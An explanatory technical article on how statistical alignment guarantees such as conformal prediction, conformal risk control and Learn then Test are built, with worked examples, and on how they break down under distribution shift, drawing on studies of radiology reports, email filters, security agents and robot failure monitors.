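# The assumptions behind statistical alignment guarantees, and what happens when they fail

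## How a statistical alignment guarantee is built

A statistical alignment guarantee is a mathematical bound on how often an AI system's outputs will be wrong, harmful or contrary to human judgement. The people who run the system collect a sample of its outputs, label each one as good or bad, and use the labels to choose a cut-off for when to trust the system. A theorem then caps the rate of bad outputs on future cases, for example at 10 percent. Applying the theorem doesn't require knowing how the model works inside, and the bound holds for a sample of a few hundred cases, not only as the sample grows without limit. In this literature, "alignment" means only that a particular output meets a stated criterion, such as agreement with a radiologist's report. It doesn't cover the goals of the system as a whole.

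The statistical methods behind these guarantees are older than language models. In the 1940s, Wilks and Wald worked on tolerance regions, which contain a stated share of a population. From the late 1990s, Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed conformal prediction, the direct ancestor of most current methods. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, Dobriban (2025) reviews how researchers have since applied such methods to generative models, and cautions that most of this work was still at the research stage, with little of it in mainstream products.

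Every statistical alignment guarantee is a bound that holds if certain assumptions hold. The easiest way to find those assumptions is to build a guarantee and note where each one is used.

### A running example

Suppose an assistant answers questions from the public and gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be acceptable. The system releases an answer only when its score reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise passes the question to a person. Before launch, staff gather 500 prompts, run the system on them and label each answer acceptable or unacceptable. These 500 labelled examples are the calibration set. The developers must not have trained the model or its confidence score on them, because the system would then probably look better on these examples than on anything that came later.

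The loss is the penalty on one case. Here it is 1 when the system releases an unacceptable answer and 0 otherwise, including when it withholds an answer. The risk is the expected loss over cases, which here is the share of all prompts that end in a released and unacceptable answer, called the joint error. The user sets a target risk α, the highest risk they will accept, which is 10 percent in everything that follows. Some methods also require a failure probability δ, the chance, over draws of the calibration set, that the guarantee is wrong.

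Most users probably have in mind the selective risk, the share of *released* answers that are unacceptable, rather than the joint error. Suppose that at some threshold the system releases 350 of the 500 answers, and 49 of those are unacceptable. The joint error in the sample is 49/500, or 9.8 percent, while the selective risk is 49/350, or 14 percent. The joint error equals the selective risk times the answer rate, which is the share of prompts that get a released answer, in this case 70 percent. (Many papers call the answer rate "coverage", which means something else in conformal prediction.) A system can therefore have a low joint error simply because it seldom answers, even if the answers it releases are poor.

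The guarantee assumes that the 500 labelled prompts and the next live one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. If we saw all 501 cases without their dates or order, each would be equally likely to be the live one. Independent draws from a single fixed distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker requirement than independence from a fixed distribution, because draws without replacement from a fixed pool are also exchangeable but are not independent. Prompts from staff testers followed by prompts from the public are not exchangeable if the public asks harder questions.

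### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses exchangeability to set a threshold by counting ranks. It is called "split" because the calibration data is kept separate from the training data. Dobriban explains the method by asking how often the system will refuse to answer, a question close to the running example.

The method first converts each confidence score into a doubt score, which is one minus the confidence, and sorts the 500 calibration doubt scores from smallest to largest. The next prompt adds a 501st score. If the 501 cases are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks. The method relies entirely on this fact, which holds regardless of how good the scores are or what distribution they follow.

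The threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest calibration score, where n is the size of the calibration set and the brackets mean rounding up. The formula uses n+1 because the new case is ranked along with the calibration cases. With n = 500 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. The new score exceeds it only if it ranks from 452 to 501 among all 501 scores. Those are 50 of the 501 ranks, so the probability is 9.98 percent. Using the 450th score instead would raise the probability to 51/501, or 10.2 percent, which is slightly over the 10 percent bound.

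A system that answers whenever the doubt score is no higher than the 451st smallest calibration score will therefore withhold at most 10 percent of its answers on average. This calculation uses no labels, so it limits only how often the system withholds answers, not how often its answers are wrong. To bound errors, the score has to involve the correct answer. In the classic version, the score measures how badly a candidate answer fits a prompt, and it is computed for the correct answer to each of the 500 calibration prompts. For a new prompt, the system returns every candidate whose score is no higher than the 451st smallest of these scores, and this set contains the correct answer with probability at least 90 percent.

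Sets of answers suit multiple-choice questions better than free text. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) reports that when a set-producing method was run on trivia questions, more than 40 percent of the sets held four or more distinct answers, and the user still had to work out which was right. For an assistant that must either give an answer or withhold it, bounding the release decision is more natural.

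### Conformal risk control on the joint error

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the rank argument to any bounded loss that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. The joint error meets this condition because raising λ can stop a bad answer from being released but can never cause one to be released.

The algorithm goes as follows on the 500 prompts. For a given λ, count the unacceptable answers that the system would release. Add one to the count, as if the next prompt were certain to go wrong. Divide by 501. Keep λ if the result is at most α, and deploy the lowest λ that passes. In symbols, λ̂ is the smallest λ for which

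(n · R̂(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set and B is the largest possible loss, here 1. With k released errors the condition is (k + 1)/501 ≤ 0.1, so k can be at most 49. In practice one slides the threshold down from the top and stops just before the fiftieth unacceptable answer would get out. If the model produced fewer than 50 unacceptable answers in the whole sample, it may release everything.

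Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the algorithm reduces to split conformal prediction when the loss is yes or no, so split conformal prediction also gives the number 49. Each unacceptable answer's score is its confidence, and each acceptable answer gets a score below all of those. The method then takes the 451st smallest of the 500 scores, which leaves 49 cases above it.

On a continuous scale, the lowest passing threshold λ equals the score of the fiftieth-ranked bad answer, so a system that releases answers scoring "greater than or equal to λ" would release that one too. The theorem rules this out by requiring the loss to be right-continuous, meaning that its value at a threshold matches its value just above. To avoid the problem, a system can either release only answers that score strictly above λ or search a fixed grid of thresholds and use the lowest one that passes.

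The proof is short, and two of its lines carry nearly all the weight. Imagine that someone also knew the label of the 501st case. Let λ′ be the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all 501 cases is at most α. The real threshold λ̂ comes from a more pessimistic count, since it charges the unseen case the maximum loss. So λ̂ can never be lower than λ′. Write L₅₀₁ for the loss on the new case. Then:

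E[L₅₀₁(λ̂)] ≤ E[L₅₀₁(λ′)]  *(monotonicity)*

E[L₅₀₁(λ′)] = E[(L₁(λ′) + … + L₅₀₁(λ′)) / 501] ≤ α  *(exchangeability)*

The monotonicity line holds because a stricter threshold cannot raise the loss. The other line relies on λ′ depending on the 501 cases only as an unordered collection. Given that collection, the new case is equally likely to be any of its members, so its expected loss is the collection's average, which λ′ keeps at or below α by definition. The argument assumes nothing else about the world, so the bound holds even if the model is poor and the confidence score is nearly random, though a random score will force the system to withhold a great deal.

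*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) separates the two lines more sharply. It treats the monotonicity line as a special case of what it calls stability: choosing the threshold without the test case raises the average loss by at most some amount β, compared with a reference rule that uses every case. Exchangeability then gives any stable rule a risk bound, provided the reference rule's average loss is at least β below the target. For a loss that only falls, β is zero. For other losses, the original algorithm can fail badly. Selective risk is one of these, because releasing one more correct answer lowers it and releasing one more wrong answer raises it.

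When the bound applies, it is close to exact. In the running example, if no scores are tied and the model errs on well over a tenth of prompts, the expected joint error is about 50/501. For general losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove under mild continuity conditions that the expected risk is at most 2B/(n+1) below α, which is 0.4 percentage points for 500 cases.

### What "expected" leaves open

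The expectation in this theorem is an average over both the next prompt and the random draw of the 500 calibration prompts. A company draws only one calibration set. Once it has used that set to fix λ̂, its system has a definite true joint error, which may be above α.

If the cases are independent, the scores have no ties and errors are plentiful, the true joint error at λ̂ varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters 50 and 451, which has a mean of 9.98 percent and a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Slightly under half of all calibration sets leave the company with a true joint error above 10 percent, and about 7 percent leave it with one above 12 percent. The theorem still holds, because it bounds the average error across calibration sets.

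The same pattern appears in experiments. In a test on images of gut polyps with 1,000 calibration images and a 10 percent target for missed tissue, Angelopoulos and colleagues report a mean risk of 9.87 percent over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Part of that spread is noise from measuring the risk on only 781 validation images, and the rest comes from which images were drawn for calibration.

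A stronger promise fixes the calibration set first. In Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, the aim is a threshold λ̂ for which

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R(λ̂) is the true risk at the chosen threshold and the probability runs over draws of the calibration set. With δ = 0.1, at least nine calibration sets in ten yield a system whose true risk is within the target. For the unlucky tenth there is no limit on the overshoot, and nobody can tell from the data whether they are in it. The same pairing of α and δ turns up in high-confidence versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where it governs whether to accept a newly trained model.

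The high-probability guarantee seems more relevant for a company that calibrates once and then answers a million prompts. The expected-risk guarantee fits better when people recalibrate often, on fresh data each time, and care about the long-run average.

### Fixed-sequence testing with a binomial bound

The stronger guarantee requires an upper bound on the true risk at a given threshold and a way to search over thresholds without invalidating that bound.

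The upper bound can be exact because each label is a yes or a no. Suppose that at λ the system releases m of the 500 answers, and k of those are wrong. If the cases are independent, k follows a binomial distribution with m trials and an error probability equal to the selective risk at λ. The (1 − δ) upper confidence bound on the selective risk is the largest error probability at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is still at least δ. This calculation needs independent cases, which is a slightly stronger assumption than the exchangeability that was enough for conformal risk control.

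If an analyst searches a thousand thresholds and picks the best-looking one, a bound that fails one time in ten for a single threshold will fail far more often. The Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds, but this makes each test much stricter when there are many thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division. The analyst writes down an order of thresholds before looking at the calibration data, usually from strictest to loosest, and tests each at the full level δ. Testing stops at the first failure, and any threshold that passed before that point is safe to use.

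The procedure needs no correction for multiple tests because only one test has to be guarded against error, the test of the first threshold in the list whose true risk exceeds α. Every earlier threshold has a true risk of at most α, so passing it does no harm. The procedure can't certify any bad threshold without passing this first one, and a single valid test passes it with probability at most δ.

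Suppose the running example uses a short list of thresholds, with α and δ both at 10 percent. At λ = 0.95, the system releases 60 answers with 1 wrong. The upper bound on the selective risk is 6.3 percent, so the threshold passes. At λ = 0.90, it releases 200 answers with 12 wrong. The bound is 8.8 percent, so this threshold also passes. At λ = 0.85, it releases 250 answers with 20 wrong. The observed error rate is 8 percent, which is under the target, but the upper bound is 10.7 percent, so the threshold fails. The company deploys λ = 0.90 and answers 40 percent of prompts.

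Conformal risk control would accept the earlier threshold, where the system released 350 answers and 49 were wrong, because the joint error is within the limit. That system and the one just described both come with a "10 percent guarantee", but they differ in how often they answer and how often those answers are wrong. The earlier system answers 70 percent of prompts and gets about one in seven released answers wrong. The one just described answers 40 percent and, with 90 percent confidence, gets at most one in ten released answers wrong.

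Part of that gap comes from the change of risk and part from the change of guarantee. Keeping the joint error and applying the binomial bound to all 500 cases, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) does for prediction sets, isolates the effect of the guarantee. Moving from a bound on the average to a bound that holds for nine calibration sets in ten lowers the permitted number of released errors from 49 to about 40.

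Very strict thresholds can release too few answers to certify. Even with no errors, fewer than 22 released answers cannot establish a selective risk below 10 percent at δ = 0.1, because 0.9 to the power 21 is still above 0.1. If the list of thresholds starts too high, the first test fails and no threshold is certified. In the image-classification experiment in *Learn then Test*, which uses 5,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos and colleagues leave out thresholds that keep fewer than 25 cases.

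Choosing a threshold from the bound instead of the observed error rate makes a large difference in practice. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, calibrated language models to judge which summary people would prefer, using 500 labelled examples and a target of 90 percent agreement with humans. When they used GPT-4 as the judge and picked the threshold from the observed error rate, 47.5 percent of 1,000 random splits met the target. A cascade of judges calibrated with the binomial bound met it in 90.8 percent of splits.

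### Conformal Alignment

The constructions so far set a threshold once and apply it to each new output. Conformal Alignment, the method of Gui and colleagues, instead takes a batch of a few hundred new outputs and selects which ones to certify. It also builds its own confidence score, so it illustrates a complete pipeline.

The method starts from a fixed model and a reference set of prompts, each paired with a reference for judging the model's output, such as an expert's answer. An alignment function compares the output with the reference and gives a true alignment score. An output counts as aligned when its score exceeds a cut-off c. New prompts have no reference, so the method cannot compute the true score and has to predict it.

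The method splits the reference set into a training set and a calibration set. It uses the training set to fit an ordinary predictor, such as logistic regression, from features that are available without a reference. These include how similar several answers to the same prompt are and the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true. Calibration cases have both a true score and a predicted one, while new cases have only a predicted score.

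Each new output then gets a p-value, a measure of how surprising its predicted score would be if the output were in fact not aligned:

p = (1 + number of calibration cases that are not aligned yet have a predicted score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration cases).

If four unacceptable calibration answers in the running example score at least as high as the new answer, the new answer's p-value is 5/501, or just under 1 percent.

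The final step, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sets how small a p-value must be for an output to be certified. It sorts the p-values of the m new outputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and certifies the k outputs with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 new answers and α at 10 percent, the answer with a p-value of 5/501 is certified if at least 100 of the new answers score as high as it does. Judging from the calibration set, roughly 10 in 1,000 answers are both unacceptable and scored this high, so if 100 are certified, about 10 of them should be bad, which is the 10 percent that α allows.

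This controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected fraction of certified outputs that are not aligned. The fraction is set to zero when the procedure certifies nothing. The theorem requires each new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, given the other new cases. It also requires predicted scores without ties, and adding a little random noise can break any ties.

The false discovery rate and selective risk both measure how many certified outputs are bad, but they average differently. Selective risk divides the expected number of bad certified outputs by the expected number certified. The false discovery rate takes the fraction within each batch and then averages over batches. If a model's outputs are never acceptable, its selective risk is 100 percent whenever it releases anything, so no procedure that ever releases an output can control it. Gui and colleagues cite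 this as an argument for the false discovery rate. The same example also shows a weakness of the false discovery rate, because a procedure that keeps it at 10 percent can still certify an entirely bad batch one time in ten if it certifies nothing the rest of the time. Like conformal risk control, false discovery rate control bounds an average over draws of the data and has no δ.

Their main example is writing radiology reports. They fine-tuned a small vision-language model, an image encoder joined to GPT-2, on 43,300 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The model wrote ten reports for each held-out X-ray. The first was the output to certify, and the agreement among all ten provided features for the predictor. To decide whether a report was aligned, they used software called CheXbert to reduce both the generated report and the radiologist's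 to 14 yes-or-no findings. The report counted as aligned if at least 12 findings matched.

In one run, the selection threshold on the predicted score was 0.592. For one X-ray, the model described a substantially enlarged heart where the radiologist had found its outline within normal limits. The predicted score was 0.194, so the procedure withheld the report. For another, the model correctly reported clear lungs and a normal heart outline. The predicted score was 0.875, so the procedure certified the report. Over 500 repetitions, the realised false discovery rate stayed at or below the target, and a reference set of about 500 cases was enough for reasonable results. However, a report could count as aligned while differing from the radiologist's on two of the 14 findings, and the paper acknowledges that CheXbert's assessment can differ from a human reader's.

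The trivia experiments show that model quality has little effect on whether the guarantee holds but a large effect on how useful it is. With a 5 percent error target, the procedure found half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, a model from 2023, but certified almost no answers from the weaker OPT-13B. The bound held for both. It failed for a simpler approach that took the model's stated probability of being right at face value and released answers above 95 percent. The model was overconfident, so the error rate exceeded the 5 percent limit.

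### Where the assumptions enter

These methods all have the same parts: data, labels, a score, a threshold rule, a reported average and a deployed system. Each part adds an assumption.

| Assumption | Where it enters | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Representative data | Exchangeability, or independent draws from one distribution | The 500 prompts resemble what the public will ask |
| Valid labels | The loss on each calibration case | "Acceptable" on the label means acceptable to the people who matter |
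| Transferable scores | Reuse of one threshold on new tasks | A score of 0.9 on a legal question carries the same risk of error as 0.9 on a billing question |
| Monotone risk | The step from λ′ to λ̂ in the conformal risk control proof | A higher λ never makes the risk worse |
| Averages that answer the user's question | The expected value that the theorem bounds | 10 percent over all prompts is the figure a particular user needs |
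| A system that stays the same | The use of old calibration results for new outputs | The model, its instructions and its users do not change after launch |

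## Calibration data that are assumed to represent deployment

The company in the running example labels 500 prompts once and then relies on them for every later prompt. The guarantee holds only if the labelled cases and the live ones are exchangeable, which requires more than a similar mix of topics. A calibration case includes the prompt, the system's answer, the confidence score and the label, so an edit to the model's instructions can break exchangeability even if the prompts stay the same. The guarantee then no longer applies, although the error rate may still be acceptable.

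Papers in this field often call their guarantees "distribution-free", meaning that the cases may follow a distribution of any shape. The term makes it easy to overlook that calibration cases and live cases must still follow the same distribution. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes to certify a system by asking it each question about ten times, taking the most frequent answer, and having a person check 50 to 100 of these answers. The paper says the guarantee needs "no assumptions about the data distribution". But the person has to check a random batch, which is exchangeable only with the rest of the pool it came from. GPT-4.1's reliability level of 94.6 percent on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, therefore applies only to questions like those in GSM8K.

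Real calibration sets are rarely random draws from live traffic. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrates email filters on messages confirmed to be legitimate. In practice, these are messages that the filter cleared automatically, an analyst reviewed or a customer vouched for, and each route favours some kinds of email over others. The paper recommends sampling so that calibration and test emails match on known features, such as whether the message still has its full technical headers, but the two sets can still differ on features that nobody thought to match.

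### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians distinguish two ways live cases can differ from calibration cases. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the relation between inputs and their correct labels stays the same. In a concept shift, that relation changes, so an output becomes more or less likely to be wrong for the same input or score.

Suppose that 450 of the 500 calibration prompts are easy and 50 are hard. The system gets 2 percent of the easy ones wrong and 30 percent of the hard ones, which makes 9 + 15 = 24 errors, or 4.8 percent. Conformal risk control with a 10 percent target allows up to 49 errors, so the system may release every answer. After launch, half of the prompts turn out to be hard. The system's error rate on each kind of prompt is unchanged, but its joint error rises to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 30 = 16 percent. The joint error passes 10 percent once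 about 29 percent of prompts are hard. A milder covariate shift, to 20 percent hard prompts for example, would also void the guarantee, although the joint error would stay under the target at 7.6 percent.

Suppose instead that the mix stays at 90 to 10 but the company changes its refund policy. Answers based on the old policy are now wrong, and the error rate on easy prompts rises from 2 to 12 percent. The joint error becomes 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 30 = 13.8 percent. This is a concept shift, which can be detected only with fresh labels, not from the prompts themselves.

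The kind of shift a company sees depends partly on what it records. If it logs the difficulty of each prompt, an increase in the share of hard prompts is a covariate shift that it can measure and correct for. If it records only confidence scores, and hard prompts get much the same scores as easy ones, the same increase raises the error rate at every score, which is a concept shift.

### A bound on the damage

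One bound on the damage uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Let ε be the distance between the distribution of a calibration case and that of a live case, and assume that the live case is independent of the calibration set. If the live case came from the calibration distribution, the probability of releasing an unacceptable answer would be at most α. Replacing that distribution with the true one changes the probability of this event, like that of any other event, by at most ε. So

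P(released and unacceptable) ≤ α + ε.

Bista and colleagues state this bound for false alarms. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2023), Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved a more general result that allows every calibration case to come from a different distribution. The user gives each calibration case a weight, fixed in advance. Each case also has a distance, which is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole dataset and its distribution after that case is swapped with the live one. The coverage lost is at most the weighted sum of these distances. A company whose users change slowly could therefore lose less coverage by giving last week's prompts more weight than last year's.

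The simple bound is usually loose. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the share of hard prompts rises by 40 points, so ε is 0.4 if the prompts within each kind stay the same. The bound on the risk is then 4.8 + 40 = 44.8 percent, while the true risk is 16 percent. The risk rises by only 11.2 points, which is the 40-point change in the mix times the 28-point gap between the two error rates. The bound would be exact only if the system never failed on easy prompts and always failed on hard ones.

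The same distance can cause a larger increase in selective risk. If a system releases 40 percent of its answers and 10 percent of those are wrong, then 4 percent of all prompts end in a released error. A shift with ε = 0.05 could turn another 5 percent of all prompts from correct releases into wrong ones, which would raise the selective risk from 10 percent to 9/40, or 22.5 percent.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows ε for a real deployment. It measures the distance between distributions of prompts and correct labels together, so estimating it would require labelling live cases, which companies use these guarantees to avoid. The bound needs an upper limit on ε, but even for the prompts alone, samples can give only a lower limit on the distance. If a classifier separates calibration prompts from an equal number of live ones with accuracy A, the distance is at least 2A − 1, so an accuracy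 of 70 percent implies a distance of at least 0.4. A better classifier might show that the distance is larger.

### Why random splits don't test the assumption

Most experiments on these methods shuffle one labelled dataset and split it into a calibration part and a test part. The shuffle makes every ordering of the cases equally likely, so the two parts are exchangeable no matter what the dataset contains. Jung and colleagues used 1,000 random splits of this kind for their results on summary preferences, and Angelopoulos and colleagues also used random splits for their results on polyp images.

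A random-split experiment is still a useful check on the code and on how the method handles ties or small samples. Zhou and Wang (2026) use one as a control in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. When they shuffled real detector scores, thresholds with a valid statistical bound missed their target in 2 of 3,000 runs, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation for the failures they found under other conditions. But a random split can't reveal that a dataset is unrepresentative, because the test cases share the dataset's peculiarities.

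In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of test, with sharply different results. Their method certifies the opening steps of a model's written reasoning. A scoring rule estimates the risk of error at each step, and the system keeps every step up to the first one whose score exceeds a threshold. The loss is 1 if the kept part includes a step the dataset marks as wrong. They set the threshold by conformal risk control with a 5 percent target. When they calibrated and tested on random parts of the same dataset, the average error rate was between 4.3 and 5.1 percent on all six datasets.

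### Tests that break the assumption on purpose

Cheung and colleagues then fitted the scores and the threshold on Arithmetic, a set of nested sums and products, and applied them unchanged to GSM8K. The kept steps contained a marked error in 14.8 percent of cases, almost three times the target. When they fitted on GSM8K and applied the result to Arithmetic, the figure was 5.1 percent.

The asymmetry probably arises because fewer Arithmetic traces contain a marked error, about 8 percent compared with about 21 percent for GSM8K. Keeping every step of every Arithmetic trace would have produced an error rate of only 8.3 percent, so the transferred threshold had little chance of producing a high one. With that threshold, the system also kept only 69 percent of the reasoning, whereas it kept 97 percent when calibrated on Arithmetic itself. The 5.1 percent is therefore weak evidence that a threshold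 from harder material is safe on easier material.

A change in difficulty within one dataset has a similar but smaller effect. With a single threshold for all of Arithmetic, the error rate was 2.3 percent on the simplest expressions and 7.3 percent on the most complex. A deployment that received only the most complex expressions would exceed the 5 percent target, even though the type of problem had not changed.

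Changing the source of the calibration data did much less harm to email filters. Bista and colleagues aimed to flag at most 1 percent of legitimate emails. They calibrated on legitimate mail from the archive of the energy company Enron and tested on mail from SpamAssassin, a public collection for developing spam filters, and then reversed the roles. BERT, a small language model that they had fine-tuned for the task, flagged 2.1 percent of the 801 SpamAssassin emails after calibration on Enron. It had flagged 1.1 percent after calibration on SpamAssassin, so the change of source added about eight emails. GPT-4o, a general chat model from 2024, flagged 0.1 percent of Enron emails after calibration on Enron and 1.7 percent after calibration on SpamAssassin. It returned only ten distinct scores, so a small change in the threshold could flag every email that shared a score. In three other combinations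 of model and direction, including both directions for Claude Sonnet 4, the rate stayed at 0.8 percent or below.

This happened even though the sources are easy to tell apart. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified an email's source with 97.7 percent accuracy across the whole collection, including spam. If it were equally accurate on equal numbers of emails from two sources, the total variation distance between those sources would be at least 0.95, and the bound α + ε would allow a false-alarm rate of 96 percent. But the guarantee depends only on how many legitimate emails score above the threshold, and emails can differ in many ways that hardly affect their scores. How different two datasets look is therefore a poor guide to how much the error rate will change.

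At the other extreme, a change of dataset can reduce coverage to zero. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies systems that first classify network traffic as normal or as one of four types of attack, and then identify the specific attack. Conformal prediction turns each stage's output into a set of candidate labels. Li tested six open language models that were trained and calibrated on one collection of traffic and run on another, then repeated the tests with the collections swapped. The tests covered only the first stage, because the attack names in the second stage differ between the collections. In all 12 tests, the sets missed the correct label in all 2,000 cases.

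In two of the tests, the model's top guess was still right 77 or 78 percent of the time. The problem was the threshold, which calibration had set very high because the models were nearly certain on familiar traffic. In one test, a label needed a probability of at least 98.8 percent to enter the set, but on the unfamiliar traffic the correct label never got more than 86.6 percent.

Between 96 and 100 percent of the sets in each test were empty, so the consequences of this failure would depend on how a system handles an empty set. If it sends every empty set to an analyst, it makes few wrong decisions but saves almost no work. If it treats an empty set as "nothing to report", it misses nearly every attack.

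### Deployments that bring new groups

A dataset usually contains groups, such as the tasks a robot performs or the programs that generated fake images, and a deployed system often receives data from groups that were absent from calibration. Zhou and Wang simulate this by keeping whole groups out of the calibration set. They control the selective risk with several upper bounds, including the exact binomial bound used in fixed-sequence testing. They set δ at 10 percent, so a valid procedure may miss its target in up to one run in ten.

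They began with six artificial groups that differed in how common errors were and how well the scores identified them. With the exact binomial bound, at most 1 percent of runs missed the risk target when all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test data. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the share rose to 11, 27 and 30 percent for risk targets of 5, 10 and 20 percent, respectively.

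Results on real data were mixed. Zhou and Wang calibrated a detector of AI-generated images on fakes from four image generators and tested it on fakes from three others. With a target error rate of 20 percent, 6 percent of runs missed the target, which is within the 10 percent allowance. They also tested four detectors that identify faulty machines by sound, using a target error rate of 40 percent because these detectors were too weak to certify much at stricter levels. When the test included new types of machine, between 18 and 26 percent of runs missed the target on three of the four detectors.

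The failure rates behind these averages depend heavily on which groups were left out. In the image experiment, no run failed if the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. If it included two, 21 percent of runs failed, and if it included all three, every run did. In the sound experiment, one type of machine, the valve, accounted for essentially all the failures. A company deploying its detector once will face only one set of new groups, so it can infer little about its own chances from a 6 percent failure rate averaged over many possible sets.

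In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a failure monitor for robots on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A vision-language-action model controls the robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor reads the model's internal activations and raises an alarm when it predicts that the robot is about to fail. The researchers used *Learn then Test* to set an alarm threshold that controls both the share of successful attempts that trigger a false alarm and the share of failures caught in time. On new attempts at familiar tasks, both targets held in every run where the procedure found a threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86 percent of such runs, depending on how strict it was, and the early-detection target held in 57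 to 90 percent.

Two earlier calibration methods met the false-alarm target on unfamiliar tasks in at most 21 percent of runs, so the newer approach appears to hold up better. However, for most targets it returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, so some percentages are based on as few as seven runs. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the percentages as trends rather than precise rates. Returning no threshold also doesn't protect against a shift, because whether the procedure returns one depends only on the calibration tasks.

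### Weighting the calibration cases

If the company knows how the mix of prompts has changed, it can weight the old cases to match the new mix. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas introduced this approach in *Conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2019). The weight of a case is its likelihood ratio, which is how common that kind of input is in deployment divided by how common it was in calibration. In the example, an easy prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a hard one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. For conformal risk control, the condition on the threshold becomes

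(Σ wᵢLᵢ(λ) + w·B) / (Σ wᵢ + w) ≤ α,

where wᵢ and Lᵢ are the weight and the loss of calibration case i, w is the weight of the new prompt, and B is 1 as before.

If the system releases everything, the 9 easy errors contribute 5 to the sum and the 15 hard errors contribute 75. The weights of the 500 cases add to 500, so the weighted error rate is 80/500 = 16 percent, which is the true rate after the shift. The condition fails, and the system has to raise its threshold. The rule is slightly stricter for a hard new prompt than for an easy one, because a hard prompt adds 5 to the count of possible errors and an easy one adds 0.56.

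Weighting reduces precision because half of the total weight now rests on 50 hard cases. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 250,000/1,389 = 180, so the 500 weighted cases are about as informative as 180 cases drawn from the new mix.

The method replaces exchangeability with three other assumptions. The shift must be a pure covariate shift, because weights can't correct for a refund policy that has changed. Every kind of prompt that arrives in deployment must also have appeared in calibration, because weights can't make up for missing examples. The company must also know the ratios. In practice it would estimate them, for example with a classifier trained to separate old prompts from new ones, and any error in the estimates would carry over to the guarantee. If the company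 believed 30 percent of its live prompts were hard when the true share was 50 percent, the weighted calibration error would be 10.4 percent instead of 16 percent.

### Separate thresholds for each group

A company that can tell easy prompts from hard ones could instead calibrate a separate threshold for each group. If the expected joint error is at most 10 percent within each group, it is at most 10 percent for any mixture of them, so the company does not need to know how the mix has changed. Conformal risk control would let the system release all its answers to the 450 easy prompts, since 9 of them are wrong and (9 + 1)/451 is 2.2 percent. For the 50 hard prompts, the condition (k + 1)/51 ≤ 0.1 allows the system to release at most k = 4 wrong answers, so the threshold has to rise until it blocks at least 11 of the 15.

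This works only if the system can recognise each live prompt's group and the cases within each group are exchangeable. It does not cover a group that was missing from calibration. For such groups, Zhou and Wang tried a cautious rule of thumb that computes a threshold for every calibration group and applies the strictest one to every prompt. On the artificial groups, this cut the share of runs that missed the target from 11–30 percent to 0–7 percent. But at a 10 percent risk target, the answer rate fell from 62 percent to 2 percent, because each group supplied few calibration cases and the hardest group set the threshold for all of them. The rule also carries no formal guarantee, since a new group may be harder than any in the calibration set.

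### Adjusting the threshold during deployment

Another approach gives up on predicting the shift and reacts to errors as they occur. Gibbs and Candès proposed it in *Adaptive conformal inference under distribution shift* (2021), where the method adjusts the nominal error level after each case. A simple variant for the running example moves the threshold itself:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(errₜ − α),

where errₜ is 1 if the system released an unacceptable answer to prompt t and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With γ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, each released error raises the threshold by 0.009 and every other prompt lowers it by 0.001. The two movements cancel out when one prompt in ten ends in a released error.

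The guarantee follows from adding up the threshold's steps. Confidence scores never exceed 1, so once the threshold is above 1, the system releases nothing, makes no errors, and the threshold starts to fall. The threshold can therefore never rise above 1.009. If it starts at 0.8, its net rise over T prompts is at most 0.209. This rise equals γ times the number of errors in excess of αT, so the share of prompts that end in a released error is at most 10 percent plus 20.9/T, which is 12.1 percent after 1,000 prompts and 10.2 percent after 10,000. The proof doesn't depend on where the prompts come from, so the bound holds for any sequence, even one an adversary picks.

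In exchange, the company must soon learn whether each released answer was acceptable. This may be realistic for a forecast that can be checked the next day, but it is much less realistic for an assistant whose users rarely report whether an answer was right. The guarantee also covers only the average over time. If the system suddenly began to give wrong answers with full confidence, the company would release 23 of them in a row before the threshold passed 1. A larger γ would shorten that run, but would also make the threshold fluctuate more in ordinary conditions.

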